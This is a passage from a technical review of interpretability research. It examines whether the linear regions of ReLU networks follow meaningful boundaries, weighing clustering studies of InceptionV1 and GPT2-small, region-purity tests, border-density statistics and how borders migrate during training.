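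In a middle layer of InceptionV1, some clusters corresponded to specific types of animal. The later layers of GPT2-small had clusters for DNA strings and for particular emotional states. In the model's first layer, one cluster of activations contained the word "is" and its contraction, and others contained dates or the forward slashes in file paths.

Clustering the patterns also gave recognisable groups. One early-layer cluster contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Others contained decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables. Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that this worked, since a pattern records whether each neuron is on or off but not how large its activation is. They explain that the pattern still preserves much of this information because each on/off state is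 a linear inequality, and thousands of inequalities together confine the activations to a small part of the space.

Some clusters were hard to name. Black and colleagues labelled one "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)", with the question mark in the original. Its examples included phrases such as "Nevertheless," and "That said," from legal documents and a text on malaria vaccines. The cluster might represent words that link arguments, words before commas, or a mixture. Whether it counts as monosemantic depends on how broad a single meaning may be. Many of the clearer clusters, such as those for decimal points and slashes, follow the form of the text more than its meaning.

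Black and colleagues state that "the majority of clusters found are monosemantic in both networks". They do not give the share or explain how they judged a cluster, so others have no score to check. They chose the image examples at random from clusters with enough images, which protects against picking the best ones, but they describe no such rule for the text examples. They also report no clusters from an untrained network for comparison. HDBSCAN leaves out isolated points, so many inputs could belong to no cluster even if a high share of the clusters are monosemantic.

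The text results have a further limitation because GPT2 uses GELU, not ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the pre-activation crosses zero. The slope of a GELU changes gradually:

| Pre-activation | Recorded state | ReLU slope | GELU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | off | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | on | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | on | 1 | 1.09 |

GPT2-small uses GELU rather than ReLU, so its activation patterns mark only approximate regions. GELU's slopes at −0.1 and 0.1 are close together, although the first input counts as off and the second as on. Its slopes at 0.1 and 2 are much further apart, although both inputs count as on. Two tokens with the same pattern can therefore receive noticeably different maps, and the map doesn't change abruptly where the pattern changes. InceptionV1 does use ReLU, but its example clusters group activation values rather than patterns. The labelled examples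 of pattern clusters come from GPT2-small, so the published examples give little direct evidence about groups of true ReLU regions.

### Directions that kept one meaning

Black and colleagues also looked for directions that cross clusters with different meanings. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations in layer 4 of GPT2-small, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of the same 64 directions with non-negative weights. Separately, they clustered the activation patterns from that layer. For each NMF direction, they checked which clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with it.

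These directions were largely monosemantic, and the same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the regions of a layer. This favours the directions view, because such features can be described without mentioning regions. A strong version of the region view would predict that even these directions cross many borders and change meaning along the way.

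The experiment did not fully test either view. It measured cosine similarity, which ignores the length of vectors and so cannot detect whether a direction's meaning changes between low and high strength. Black and colleagues also plotted only the activations with the highest similarities, where a consistent meaning is most likely.

The experiment also did not test the original prediction, which concerns polysemantic directions. Individual neurons in these networks still appeared highly polysemantic. A direct test would take one of these neurons, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and check whether the noses and poles that activate it fall into separate region groups.

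### The objection to clustering whole vectors

Even that test might not show that regions are needed. A commenter on the online version distinguished two claims that clustering could support. The first is that inputs with similar meanings have similar activation vectors, which the commenter found intuitive and thought was all the published clusters showed. The second is that a single polysemantic direction separates into meaningful parts based only on position along it. The commenter said this would be surprising and strong evidence for the region view.

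Suppose the dog-nose neuron takes values between 2 and 3 for metal poles and between 5 and 6 for dog noses. A threshold at 4 on this neuron alone would then separate the two meanings. The directions view does not explain this separation because it treats a larger value as more of the same feature. If instead poles and noses both give values between 2 and 6, the neuron's value no longer distinguishes them, but clustering whole vectors may still do so because other neurons respond to fur or to metal. In that case, the separation comes from other directions, and the directions view explains it.

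After Sharkey confirmed that the researchers had clustered whole vectors, the commenter asked whether they had also clustered positions along single directions. The thread contains no answer, so the objection stands. The clusters are consistent with the region view but do not favour it over the alternative.

Sharkey came closest to a reply in a separate comment about why the researchers chose clustering. They wanted to capture the single meaning of small areas of activation space, but only "on one level of abstraction". That meaning could be a combination of features, which clustering can't separate. For example, a cluster of pictures of dogs on grass might count as having one meaning, although "dog" and "grass" are separate features. Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the patterns instead, but expected them to interact in ways that meant they couldn't simply be added together.

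If any recurring combination of features can count as one meaning, a sufficiently small group of inputs will nearly always qualify as monosemantic. The claim needs a fixed standard for what counts as one meaning, and clustering does not supply one.

### Building a simpler model from pattern clusters

More recently, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) used pattern clusters in *REALM* to replace a network with a model that is easier to interpret. They observe that a trained network's exact patterns can be nearly unique to each input, which makes single regions poor units of explanation. They first train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. They then cluster the student's patterns into 10 to 150 groups, called regimes, and fit a separate linear model in each. They use another linear model to explain which features place an input in which regime.

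The method groups whole regions of the student's hidden layer into regimes. An input's regime depends only on its activation pattern, so inputs from the same region always go to the same regime. However, the original network may divide the inputs into different regions.

In a test with a known answer, Cheng and colleagues drew 2,000 points in a square and generated outputs from five linear formulas, each applying to one part of the square. The regimes matched the five parts more closely than the groups from two earlier methods that cluster activation values. This shows that pattern clusters can recover the places where a function changes, which is what ReLU borders mark, but the test did not examine whether the clusters follow meaning.

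The image regimes do reflect meaning, although not mainly class. The MNIST regimes that Cheng and colleagues display separate images of the same digit by writing style. One contains formal 1s, another strongly slanted 1s, and a third thin upright 1s. On CIFAR-10, one regime contains close-ups of dogs' heads, another contains dogs seen from the side, and two contain full-body shots. Several regimes group trucks by the direction they face. Another contains mostly white dogs on blue backgrounds, along with bluish trucks. The differences between regimes were less clear for photographs of flowers.

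Each displayed regime contains images of more than one class. Cheng and colleagues found further evidence of this mixing when they replaced the linear model in each regime with the proportions of the classes found there. Performance fell on all three image datasets, whereas these proportions would have been enough to classify the images if every regime had held a single class. Performance also fell on the three tables of numerical data, where some tasks predict a quantity. They ran this experiment to show that predictive performance comes mostly from the linear models rather than the grouping.

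One linear model per regime nearly matched the original network on MNIST but did clearly worse than it on the tables of numerical data. For predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the typical error (root-mean-square) was 142, against 89 for the original network. Regions with similar patterns therefore do not always have maps similar enough for a single linear model to replace them. Using more regimes does not reliably fix this, since the error on the bicycle data was lowest with 10 regimes and rose as their number increased. Cheng and colleagues link this rise to the smaller amount of data available for each model.

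The evidence that people can understand the regimes comes from looking at small random samples of images in selected regimes. Cheng and colleagues did not ask people to label the regimes without knowing the groupings, or compare the regimes with clusters from an untrained student. Slant, pose and background colour each change many pixels, so an untrained network might also group images by these features.

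Both REALM and the K-means test of He and colleagues divided MNIST activation patterns into ten groups. The K-means groups matched the ten digits almost perfectly in VGG-18, while the groups in REALM's student mixed digits and followed handwriting style. The two methods measure distance differently, but depth may also matter. REALM's patterns come from a single hidden layer above a simple feature extractor, and He and colleagues found that K-means reached only about 70% on networks with one hidden layer. Similar patterns can reflect similar class or similar appearance, depending on the network and the layers included.

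## Testing whether one region holds one class

When almost every region contains a single data point, class labels cannot be used to test whether a region holds only one class. But each class score is an affine function of the input inside a region, so one can work out exactly which classes the network predicts there, regardless of where the data fall.

The test checks only the predicted class, which is not the same as meaning. A region where the network always predicts "dog" may contain images that a person would describe differently, and two images that look the same to a person may get different predictions.

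### The test for a single region

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give the inequalities that the test needs. For a classifier with Q classes, the steps are:

1. Run one input through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Write one linear inequality for each neuron. The pre-activation must be positive if the neuron is on, and zero or negative if it is off. If the inputs have natural limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, add two inequalities for each input.
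3. Choose a class k and add Q − 1 inequalities, which require the score for k to exceed every other score. If the score for class j in this region is wⱼ·x + cⱼ, these are (wₖ − wⱼ)·x + (cₖ − cⱼ) > 0 for every j other than k.
4. Check whether any point satisfies all the inequalities at once.

The last step is a linear feasibility problem. Standard linear programming software either finds a point of class k in the region or shows that none exists. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every class shows which classes occur in the region, and the region is pure if only one does.

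The earlier two-neuron classifier has the score ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 and assigns class A when the score is positive. In the region where both neurons are on, class A requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, which (1, 1) satisfies, and class B requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which (0.3, 0.3) satisfies. Both classes are feasible, so the region is mixed. In the region where both neurons are off, the score is −1 everywhere. Class A would require −1 > 0, which is impossible, so the region contains only class B and is pure.

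Whether a region holds one class can depend on the limits on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ cannot exceed 0.4, the score in the first region is at most −0.2, so the region contains only class B. For images, the usual limits allow every combination of pixel values, and most of these combinations look like noise.

One region is easy to test, even in a fairly large network. With 3,072 neurons and 784 pixels, the test has 3,072 + 2 × 784 = 4,640 inequalities before adding those for the class. The difficulty is the number of regions. Xu and colleagues move from region to region by flipping one neuron's state and checking whether the new pattern is possible. In the worst case, a network with one hidden layer of M neurons requires 2^M checks. Searching only a small box around an input helps because the search can ignore neurons whose borders miss the box, but the worst-case number of checks still grows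 exponentially with the number of neurons that remain.

Xu and colleagues searched such boxes around 50 test images for a digit classifier with 60 hidden neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found an altered image with a different prediction for 11 of the 50. At 0.05, many of the altered images they found lay in the same region as the original, so those regions hold more than one predicted class. Other searches passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding a different prediction. However, the alterations in the examples they display are barely visible, and a person would see the same digit before and after, so a region can hold more than one predicted class without containing any difference in meaning.

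### Regions around test images

In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) counted the classes in regions that contain real images. They call the region around a test image a "manifold region". Their main networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and classified MNIST digits.

They chose 1,000 test images at random. For each image and each of the ten digits, they searched the image's region for the point where the network assigned that digit the highest probability. If the network classified this point as the digit in question, they counted the digit as present. They repeated the experiment with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average number of classes per region was:

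| Data and learning rate | Plain network | With batch normalisation | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.001 | 1.116 | 1.083 | 1.012 |
| MNIST, 0.0001 | 8.766 | 2.622 | 1.048 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 7.811 | 9.984 | 2.901 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activations, and dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

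With an average of 1.116 digits per region, at most about 116 of the 1,000 regions held more than one digit. With an average of 8.766, at least 86% did, since no region can hold more than ten. Yet the two plain MNIST networks had almost the same test accuracy, 97.8% and 98.0%. A network can therefore classify digits well whether its regions are mostly pure or mostly mixed, so purity is a poor measure of what it has learned.

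Dropout reduced the number of classes per region in every comparison. Batch normalisation reduced it in the MNIST networks but raised it in the CIFAR-10 network, where nearly every region contained all ten classes. Zhang and Wu also measured the largest ball that fits inside each region. Regions on the boundary between a test image and another class were usually narrower than those around test images, and dropout made these boundary regions even narrower.

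The search can miss classes, so the true averages may be higher. For example, the network might assign three classes probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% at one point in a region, and 40%, 45% and 15% at another. It predicts the first class at the first point, but a search for that class's highest probability may end at the second point, where the network predicts the second class. The search would then count the first class as absent from the region. The linear feasibility test avoids this problem because it compares the scores directly.

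The other classes may also lie far from the test image. Zhang and Wu recorded the largest distance between each test image and the ten points they had found for it, which averaged about 24 to 26 in the plain MNIST networks. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so opposite corners of the image space were 56 apart. Much of a region that wide may contain nothing that looks like a digit, and a second predicted class there is weak evidence of how the network treats real images.

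Zhang and Wu say their results contradict a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick that two points in the same region are unlikely to be classified differently. Hanin and Rolnick's original remark was narrower, made while estimating how far an input typically is from an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes the prediction. They reasoned that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a border probably share a region, and "hence are unlikely to be classified differently".

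The mixed regions contradict the broader claim, but the original remark can still hold for inputs very close together, because an affine score changes little over a short distance. Hanin and Rolnick's upper figure for the average distance to a border is about 1.5/n. If that holds for 3,072 neurons, the distance is below 0.0005, compared with the 24 or more that Zhang and Wu measured across a region. Hanin and Rolnick also trained at a learning rate of 0.001, and at that rate most of Zhang and Wu's MNIST regions contained only one digit.

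### Proving that a partial pattern implies a class

A proof that the network predicts one class throughout a region may cover only one data point. To cover more inputs, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the states of only some neurons. Such a partial pattern includes every region where those neurons have the fixed states. They then tried to prove that the network predicts one class for all inputs that match the pattern.

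Their small example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. If the first neuron in the second layer is on and the second is off, the score for class 1 is positive and the score for class 2 is its negative, so the network always predicts class 1. Both (1, −1) and (1, 0) match this pattern, but they lie in different regions because a first-layer neuron with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ is off at (1, −1) and on at (1, 0). A proof that this pattern always gives class 1 therefore covers more than one region.

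To find patterns in larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues recorded which neurons in a layer were on for each of many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the output from these states. Each path through the tree gave a candidate pattern. They then used the Reluplex solver to search for an input that fit the pattern but produced a different output. If it found one, they added more neurons to the pattern and tried again.

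The test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and chooses between five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One pattern in the fifth layer, for "clear of conflict", matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, or 28%. This share was measured before the pattern was tightened for the proof. A later proof that used the same pattern required fixing 48 neurons in that layer, so the proved version may cover fewer inputs.

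They also proved 3,600 narrower patterns, which fixed neurons in the earlier layers as well. Together these covered only 5,532 inputs, or 1.4% of the data, an average of about 1.5 inputs per pattern. Each proof took about a minute. Fixing more neurons made the patterns easier to prove but brought back the problem of regions with a single input.

A pattern that guarantees "clear of conflict" can cover more than one kind of situation, such as two aircraft that are far apart and two that are flying away from each other. To get closer to a reason, Gopinath and colleagues looked for the smallest set of input values that still guaranteed a pattern. For one pattern, fixing the distance between the aircraft and two angles was enough, so their speeds made no difference. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about. Such a description is possible because each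 input, unlike a pixel, is a named physical quantity.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) applied the method to an MNIST classifier. A rule for the digit 2 fixed the on/off states of 15 of the 32 neurons in one layer. It matched 917 training images, about 16% of the correctly classified 2s. Of the test images that matched, 95% were correctly classified 2s. The solver proved that matching inputs could not be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but ran out of time for 0, 1 and 3.

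A rule for the digit 5 did much better, matching 4,332 training images, or 81% of the correctly classified 5s. The solver completed the proof in 15 seconds. But this rule used thresholds far from zero, so it did not follow the borders between regions. It also used the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, and required a high value for 5 and limited values for the others. This comes close to restating the network's answer. Both proofs apply only to inputs whose pixel and neuron values stay within the ranges found in the matching training images.

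### What the borders look like to people

Proving that a region holds one class does not show what its borders represent. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* by displaying borders as images. Plotting each pixel's weight in a neuron's pre-activation shows which pixels push an image towards one side of the border or the other.

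The networks had ten hidden neurons and were trained on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing and accessories. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another coats from pullovers. The networks used for the border images were trained with constraints that kept the weights non-negative and mostly zero, which makes them easier to read.

Chu and colleagues judged the border images easy to understand. In the network for boots and bags, one border image showed features of a boot and another showed features of a bag. They did not test whether other people would interpret the images the same way.

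The regions were much less selective than the border images might suggest. The three regions with the most training images in each network contained:

| Region | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 3,991 boots, 3,997 bags | 3,932 coats, 3,942 pullovers |
| Second | 9 boots, 0 bags | 32 coats, 10 pullovers |
| Third | 0 boots, 3 bags | 18 coats, 0 pullovers |

Almost every boot and bag activated both the boot neuron and the bag neuron, so neither neuron's border separated the two classes. The affine map inside the largest region separated them with 99.9% accuracy. A border can therefore look meaningful even when the regions on either side do not correspond to classes. These networks are very small, which helps explain why so many images share a region.

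Chu and colleagues suggest that the smaller coat and pullover regions hold difficult images, which makes the rest easier to separate with a flat boundary. They point out that the map in the largest region was more accurate than a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) trained on all the images with similar constraints.

These results do not support this explanation. The map classified 89.4% of its 7,874 images correctly. If it had misclassified all 126 images that were set aside, its accuracy on the full 8,000 would still be 88%. Logistic regression reached only 84.7% on the full set without the constraints, and less with them. A single flat cut could therefore have beaten logistic regression on the full set.

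### Turning the network into a decision tree

Chu and colleagues listed only the regions that contained training data. RENTT, the method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), represents a whole network exactly as a decision tree. Each level of the tree checks the state of one neuron. A path from the root to a leaf gives an activation pattern, and the leaf holds the affine map for the region with that pattern.

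The tree can become very large because each additional neuron can double the number of paths. Monke and colleagues' conversion method is faster and uses less memory than an earlier one, but they report that it may still not scale to image tasks.

Each check also combines many input features, which makes the tree hard to read directly. Monke and colleagues therefore use the affine maps to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output, whether for one decision, a group of inputs or a whole dataset. In test cases where they knew the correct contributions, RENTT matched them, while common approximate methods such as LIME and SHAP did not.

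These explanations describe exactly what the network computes, but a region can still contain more than one class. Unlike a leaf in an ordinary classification tree, which assigns one class to every input that reaches it, a leaf in a RENTT tree holds a formula that can assign different classes to different inputs.

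## Counting borders between classes and within them

Black and colleagues' second prediction was that the line between the activations for a dog and a teapot would cross more polytope borders per unit of length than the line between the activations for two dogs. They tested this in InceptionV1, and their result is the most direct evidence for the claim that polytope boundaries follow semantic boundaries.

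### The comparison in InceptionV1

The test uses border density instead of the number of borders because two vectors can have more borders between them just by being farther apart. Suppose two dog pictures produce activation vectors that are 60 units apart and whose patterns differ in 180 neurons, while a dog and a teapot produce vectors that are 100 units apart and whose patterns differ in 330 neurons. The second pair's count is 83% higher, but its border density is only 10% higher (330/100 = 3.3, compared with 180/60 = 3.0).

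Black and colleagues then divided each density by the average over all pairs. In the example, the average is 3.15, so the two pairs' densities are about 95% and 105% of it.

Same-class pairs had a lower average density than different-class pairs in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. Black and colleagues compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and obtained t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The gap was larger in layers closer to the output. The researchers had expected this because early layers respond to lines and curves, which reveal little about class. For example, two dogs may consist of quite different lines even though both have fur and a face.

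The tiny p-value means that chance would almost never produce such a gap if the pairs were independent, not that the gap is large. Black and colleagues call the gap small, and their plot makes it look bigger because the axis starts at 80% of the average density.

The t-test result gives a rough estimate of the gap relative to the spread of the densities. If both groups had the same size and spread, 1873.3 degrees of freedom would mean about 938 pairs in each, and the averages would differ by 14.7 × √(2/938), or 0.68 standard deviations. If the densities were also normally distributed, a random different-class pair would have a higher density than a random same-class pair about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If there were far more different-class pairs than same-class pairs, the gap could be as small as 0.34 standard deviations, and the 68% would fall to about 60%. The density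 between two images therefore only weakly predicts whether they belong to the same class.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Black and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used or whether any image appears in more than one. The degrees of freedom imply at least 1,876 pairs. That would take at least 3,752 images if none were repeated, but only 62 if every image were paired with every other (62 × 61/2 = 1,891). Each image would then appear in 61 pairs, so one unusual image could shift 61 of the densities.

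Such repeats would make the p-value too small, but the result would stay significant at the usual 5% level unless the standard error were understated by more than a factor of seven. There are more serious doubts about the measure.

### Whether dividing by distance is enough

Dividing by the straight-line distance removes the effect of distance only if the Hamming distance grows in proportion to it. There are reasons to expect both faster and slower growth.

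One reason is that the Hamming distance leaves out neurons that switch and then switch back. Suppose every neuron switches at random points along a line, on average 0.2 times per unit of length, whatever the classes of the two images. After a distance d, the neurons in a different state are those that have switched an odd number of times, and their share is (1 − e^(−0.4d))/2. At a distance of 1 this is 16.5%. At a distance of 1.5 it is 22.6%, or 15.0% per unit. The measured density is therefore 9% lower on the longer line, although both lines cross borders at the same rate.

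Different-class pairs are usually further apart, so this effect lowers their measured density. Because that works against the prediction, the effect cannot explain the result, and the true gap is, if anything, larger than the measured one.

The position of the borders can have the opposite effect. Suppose all borders are flat, pass through the origin and have random tilts, and all activation vectors have length 1. The share of neurons that differ between two vectors is then the angle between them divided by 180°:

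| Angle | Distance | Neurons that differ | Density (per unit of length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.00 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90° | 1.41 | 50.0% | 35.4% |

Border density is 6% higher between the more distant pair, even though the borders are random. The line between widely separated vectors passes closer to the origin, where these borders are more crowded. This effect could produce the predicted gap without any link between borders and meaning.

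Neither calculation shows how large these effects are in InceptionV1, because it has biases and many layers. But an error of a few per cent matters when the measured gap is small, and Black and colleagues' scaling experiments did find a dense band of borders between the activation vectors and the origin.

The comparison with an untrained network does not rule out distance as the explanation. The untrained network has not learned to separate classes, so its same-class and different-class pairs probably lie at more similar distances. An effect of distance would then be weak in the untrained network and strong in the trained one, which is the pattern Black and colleagues found. Distance could also explain why the gap grows in later layers, because a trained classifier generally moves the classes further apart from layer to layer.

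Black and colleagues also noticed that the untrained network's activations converged on the same output for different inputs. They suspected batch normalisation was the cause but did not investigate. If the later activations are almost identical for all images, the patterns are unlikely to differ much by class. Comparing same-class and different-class pairs at equal distances would be more informative.

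### Counting every crossing on a path between digits

Black and colleagues also mapped border density. They placed a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 points on the plane in activation space that contains the vectors for three images, and computed the Hamming distance between neighbouring points. Borders were densest between the three images. But the network has so many borders that they could not see a difference between classes on such maps, so they turned to pairs.

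They adapted the mapping method from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018), which also contains an earlier comparison of classes. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST. For each trained network, they drew a circle in input space through three training images, either of the same digit or of three different digits. They sampled about a million points on the circle, added up the Hamming distances between successive points, and averaged the results over the 128 networks.

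With such small steps, a neuron that switches on and off again correctly counts twice. The circles also avoid the area near the origin, where borders crowd together. Novak and colleagues had scaled all images to the same length, so a circle through three of them stays at the same distance from the origin throughout.

Crossings were rarer near the training images than between them. Circles through different digits also had more crossings than circles through a single digit. These results agree with the prediction, and the network was small enough for a nearly complete count.

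The difference may not be due to class. A blend of two 3s still looks roughly like a 3, while a blend of a 3 and an 8 may look like neither. Novak and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the network is less stable away from realistic images, since the path between different digits strays further from them. They add that this need not hold for more complex images. Images of the same digit are also closer together, so the circle through them is smaller, which alone would lower the count per step.

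A second experiment isolates the effect of the labels. Novak and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical networks on CIFAR-10, one with correct labels and one with random labels. Both networks learned their training labels perfectly. The researchers then shifted images sideways by small amounts and counted the borders each image crossed. Images generally crossed fewer borders in the networks trained on correct labels.

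The images were the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference. A network that can use a general rule needs fewer borders around each image than one that has to memorise arbitrary labels. But shifting an image does not change its class, so this experiment cannot show whether the remaining borders lie between classes.

### Borders that barely change the output

Even a perfect count gives every border equal weight. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues argue that regions are not all equal, since many neighbouring ones may have almost the same affine map. A function with many regions can therefore be close to a straight line.

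"Absolute deviation" measures how much a network's output bends along a path. It is the area between the actual output and a straight line joining the outputs at the two ends of the path. For ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, the output is 0 up to the border at x = 0 and then rises to 1, so the absolute deviation is 0.5. For 0.01·ReLU(x), it is 0.005. Both functions have one border on the path, so their border density is the same, but the first bends a hundred times as much.

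To compare this measure with border density, Gamba and colleagues wrote an algorithm that calculates where a path meets the next border, crosses it and repeats. It finds every region that contains more than a tiny length of the path, and it works on networks as large as ResNet18. They applied it to 1,024 closed paths, each running through eight shifted copies of a CIFAR training image.

Density and absolute deviation were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation across paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that both measures put the paths in the same order. The two measures also responded differently to wrong labels. Gamba and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with noise, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. Compared with training on clean labels, the results were:

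| Network | Paths with higher absolute deviation | Paths with higher border density |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet18 | 99–100% | 78–100% |

Harder labels made the function bend more in both networks, but the number of borders fell in VGG8 and rose in ResNet18. Border density alone is therefore not enough to determine which network learned the more irregular function.

These results weaken the inference from more borders to a greater change in meaning. They do not contradict Black and colleagues, who compared pairs of images within one network rather than comparing different networks. But an image of a dog and an image of a teapot could have many borders between them that hardly affect any class score. Black and colleagues' density gives every border the same weight. Weighting each border by how much it changes the affine map, which is the product ‖u‖‖v‖ from the rank-one formula,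 would separate important borders from trivial ones.

### Where borders go during training

If polytope borders come to reflect classes, they should move toward the boundaries between classes as the network learns. This is easiest to see with two-dimensional data, where one can draw every region. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained small networks on such data and displayed the regions beside the decision boundaries.

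One of Qi and Wei's datasets had points scattered evenly over a square, each randomly labelled 0 or 1. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, it had 4,212 regions when trained on 500 points, but only 35 when trained on 10,000. They suggest that the larger set had too many points for the network to memorise.

The labels were meaningless in both cases, but the number of regions almost quadrupled in one and collapsed in the other. An increase in regions during training is therefore not evidence that their boundaries follow semantic boundaries.

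Novak and colleagues instead mapped the borders of the last hidden layer in a 15-layer network trained on MNIST, using a slice of input space through three training images. Before training, the borders ran in all directions. Afterwards, they were unevenly distributed, and the three images lay in areas with few borders.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. A network "groks" when it starts to perform well on new data long after it has learned its training data. Humayun and colleagues found that networks also often become resistant to adversarial examples long after their accuracy on ordinary test images has levelled off.

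To count the borders near each image, they placed a tiny shape around it with 50 corners, two for each of 25 random directions at right angles to one another. The corners were usually 0.005 from the image. They ran the corners through the network and counted the neurons that were on at some corners and off at others. Each such neuron has a border passing through the shape, although the count is approximate in later layers because the earlier layers distort the shape.

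In a network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the number of borders near the images fell at first, rose as the network learned the training labels, and fell again after about 10,000 training steps. In this last phase, it also fell around random points. To find where the borders had gone, Humayun and colleagues used a program called SplineCam to calculate their exact positions on a slice through three training images. They found that many had gathered around the decision boundary.

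They report region counts for four windows of equal area in one such network, whose initial weights were eight times their normal size. Two windows near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two away from it contained 32,018 and 33,273. The density was about three times as high near the boundary. This difference is much bigger than the one in InceptionV1, but it comes from four windows in a single small network after very long training.

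Borders can be expected to concentrate near the decision boundary because a classifier's scores have to change quickly there and can stay nearly flat elsewhere. A ReLU network can change its slope only at a border, so a sharp but continuous transition needs borders close by. Zhang and Wu's finding that regions on the decision boundary are usually narrower is consistent with this explanation. Humayun and colleagues accept it as the reason for where the borders go, but they cannot explain why the borders move there so late in training.

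*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a partial theory of why borders near the images become rarer late in training. Early in training, the weights of some networks stay close to their starting values, and in shallow networks this keeps the local density of borders nearly constant. Later, under certain assumptions, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) limits the density. In experiments, stronger weight decay typically led to lower density. The limit does not depend on which classes the borders separate.

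### Migration without meaning, and without migration

Humayun and colleagues describe polytope borders migrating toward the network's own decision boundary. When the labels are correct, this boundary roughly coincides with a semantic boundary between classes, so the polytope borders gather near that too.

Training on random labels separates the decision boundary from semantic boundaries, because the labels have nothing to do with what the images show. Humayun and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random labels, and the number of borders near the images again rose and later fell. The fall came later when there were more images to memorise. If the borders moved to the decision boundary in these networks too, they moved to a place where meaning does not change. The results give only the count near the images, so this move is an inference, but it fits the explanation based on slope,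 which works for any labels.

The migration results support the narrower version of Black and colleagues' prediction, which concerns inputs of different classes. The broader version predicts that borders are denser between distinct features than between similar ones. Supporting it would require evidence about features that are not training labels, which none of these counts provides.

Batch normalisation also complicates the narrower version. It subtracts a neuron's average pre-activation over a batch of images, which pulls the neuron's border towards the middle of the data. Humayun and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to a CIFAR-10 network raised the number of borders near the images and weakened the migration. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet, the number of borders near test images kept rising, with no sign of migration.

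The InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used also has batch normalisation. They mention in a footnote that the original design did not, but the version in the PyTorch library does. Migration is therefore an uncertain explanation for their result. Both findings can still be true, because borders could become more common everywhere and still increase fastest between classes. The measurements also differ. Humayun and colleagues counted borders close to images in input space, while Black and colleagues compared the stretches between images in a hidden layer's space.

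### Learning classes without labels

Networks can also learn to tell classes apart without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns similar representations for altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped version and a blurred one. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) reports that such networks had far fewer regions than networks trained with labels.

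Muthivhi and van Zyl used SplineCam to count the regions on a plane through three images from different classes. They compared seven training methods, including standard classifier training and two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. SimCLR brings copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart, while SimSiam only brings copies together.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
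|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |

On Fashion-MNIST, SimCLR came within five percentage points of the classifier with about a tenth as many regions. A network can therefore represent much of the difference between classes without putting many borders between them. The density prediction, however, concerns the ratio of borders between classes to borders within them. Muthivhi and van Zyl drew no planes through three images of the same class, so their counts lack the within-class half of that comparison and do not refute the prediction.

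A low region count does not show that a network groups images sensibly either, because a network that no longer distinguishes between images can also have few regions. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that SimSiam needs, the network began to represent all images in the same way, and only 5% of its initial regions remained after about 150 training steps.

### When activation patterns settle

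Whether borders can carry meaning also depends on when in training they stop moving past the data. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) propose in *Regime Change Hypothesis* that activation patterns settle early in training, and that the weights then keep changing within largely fixed regions.

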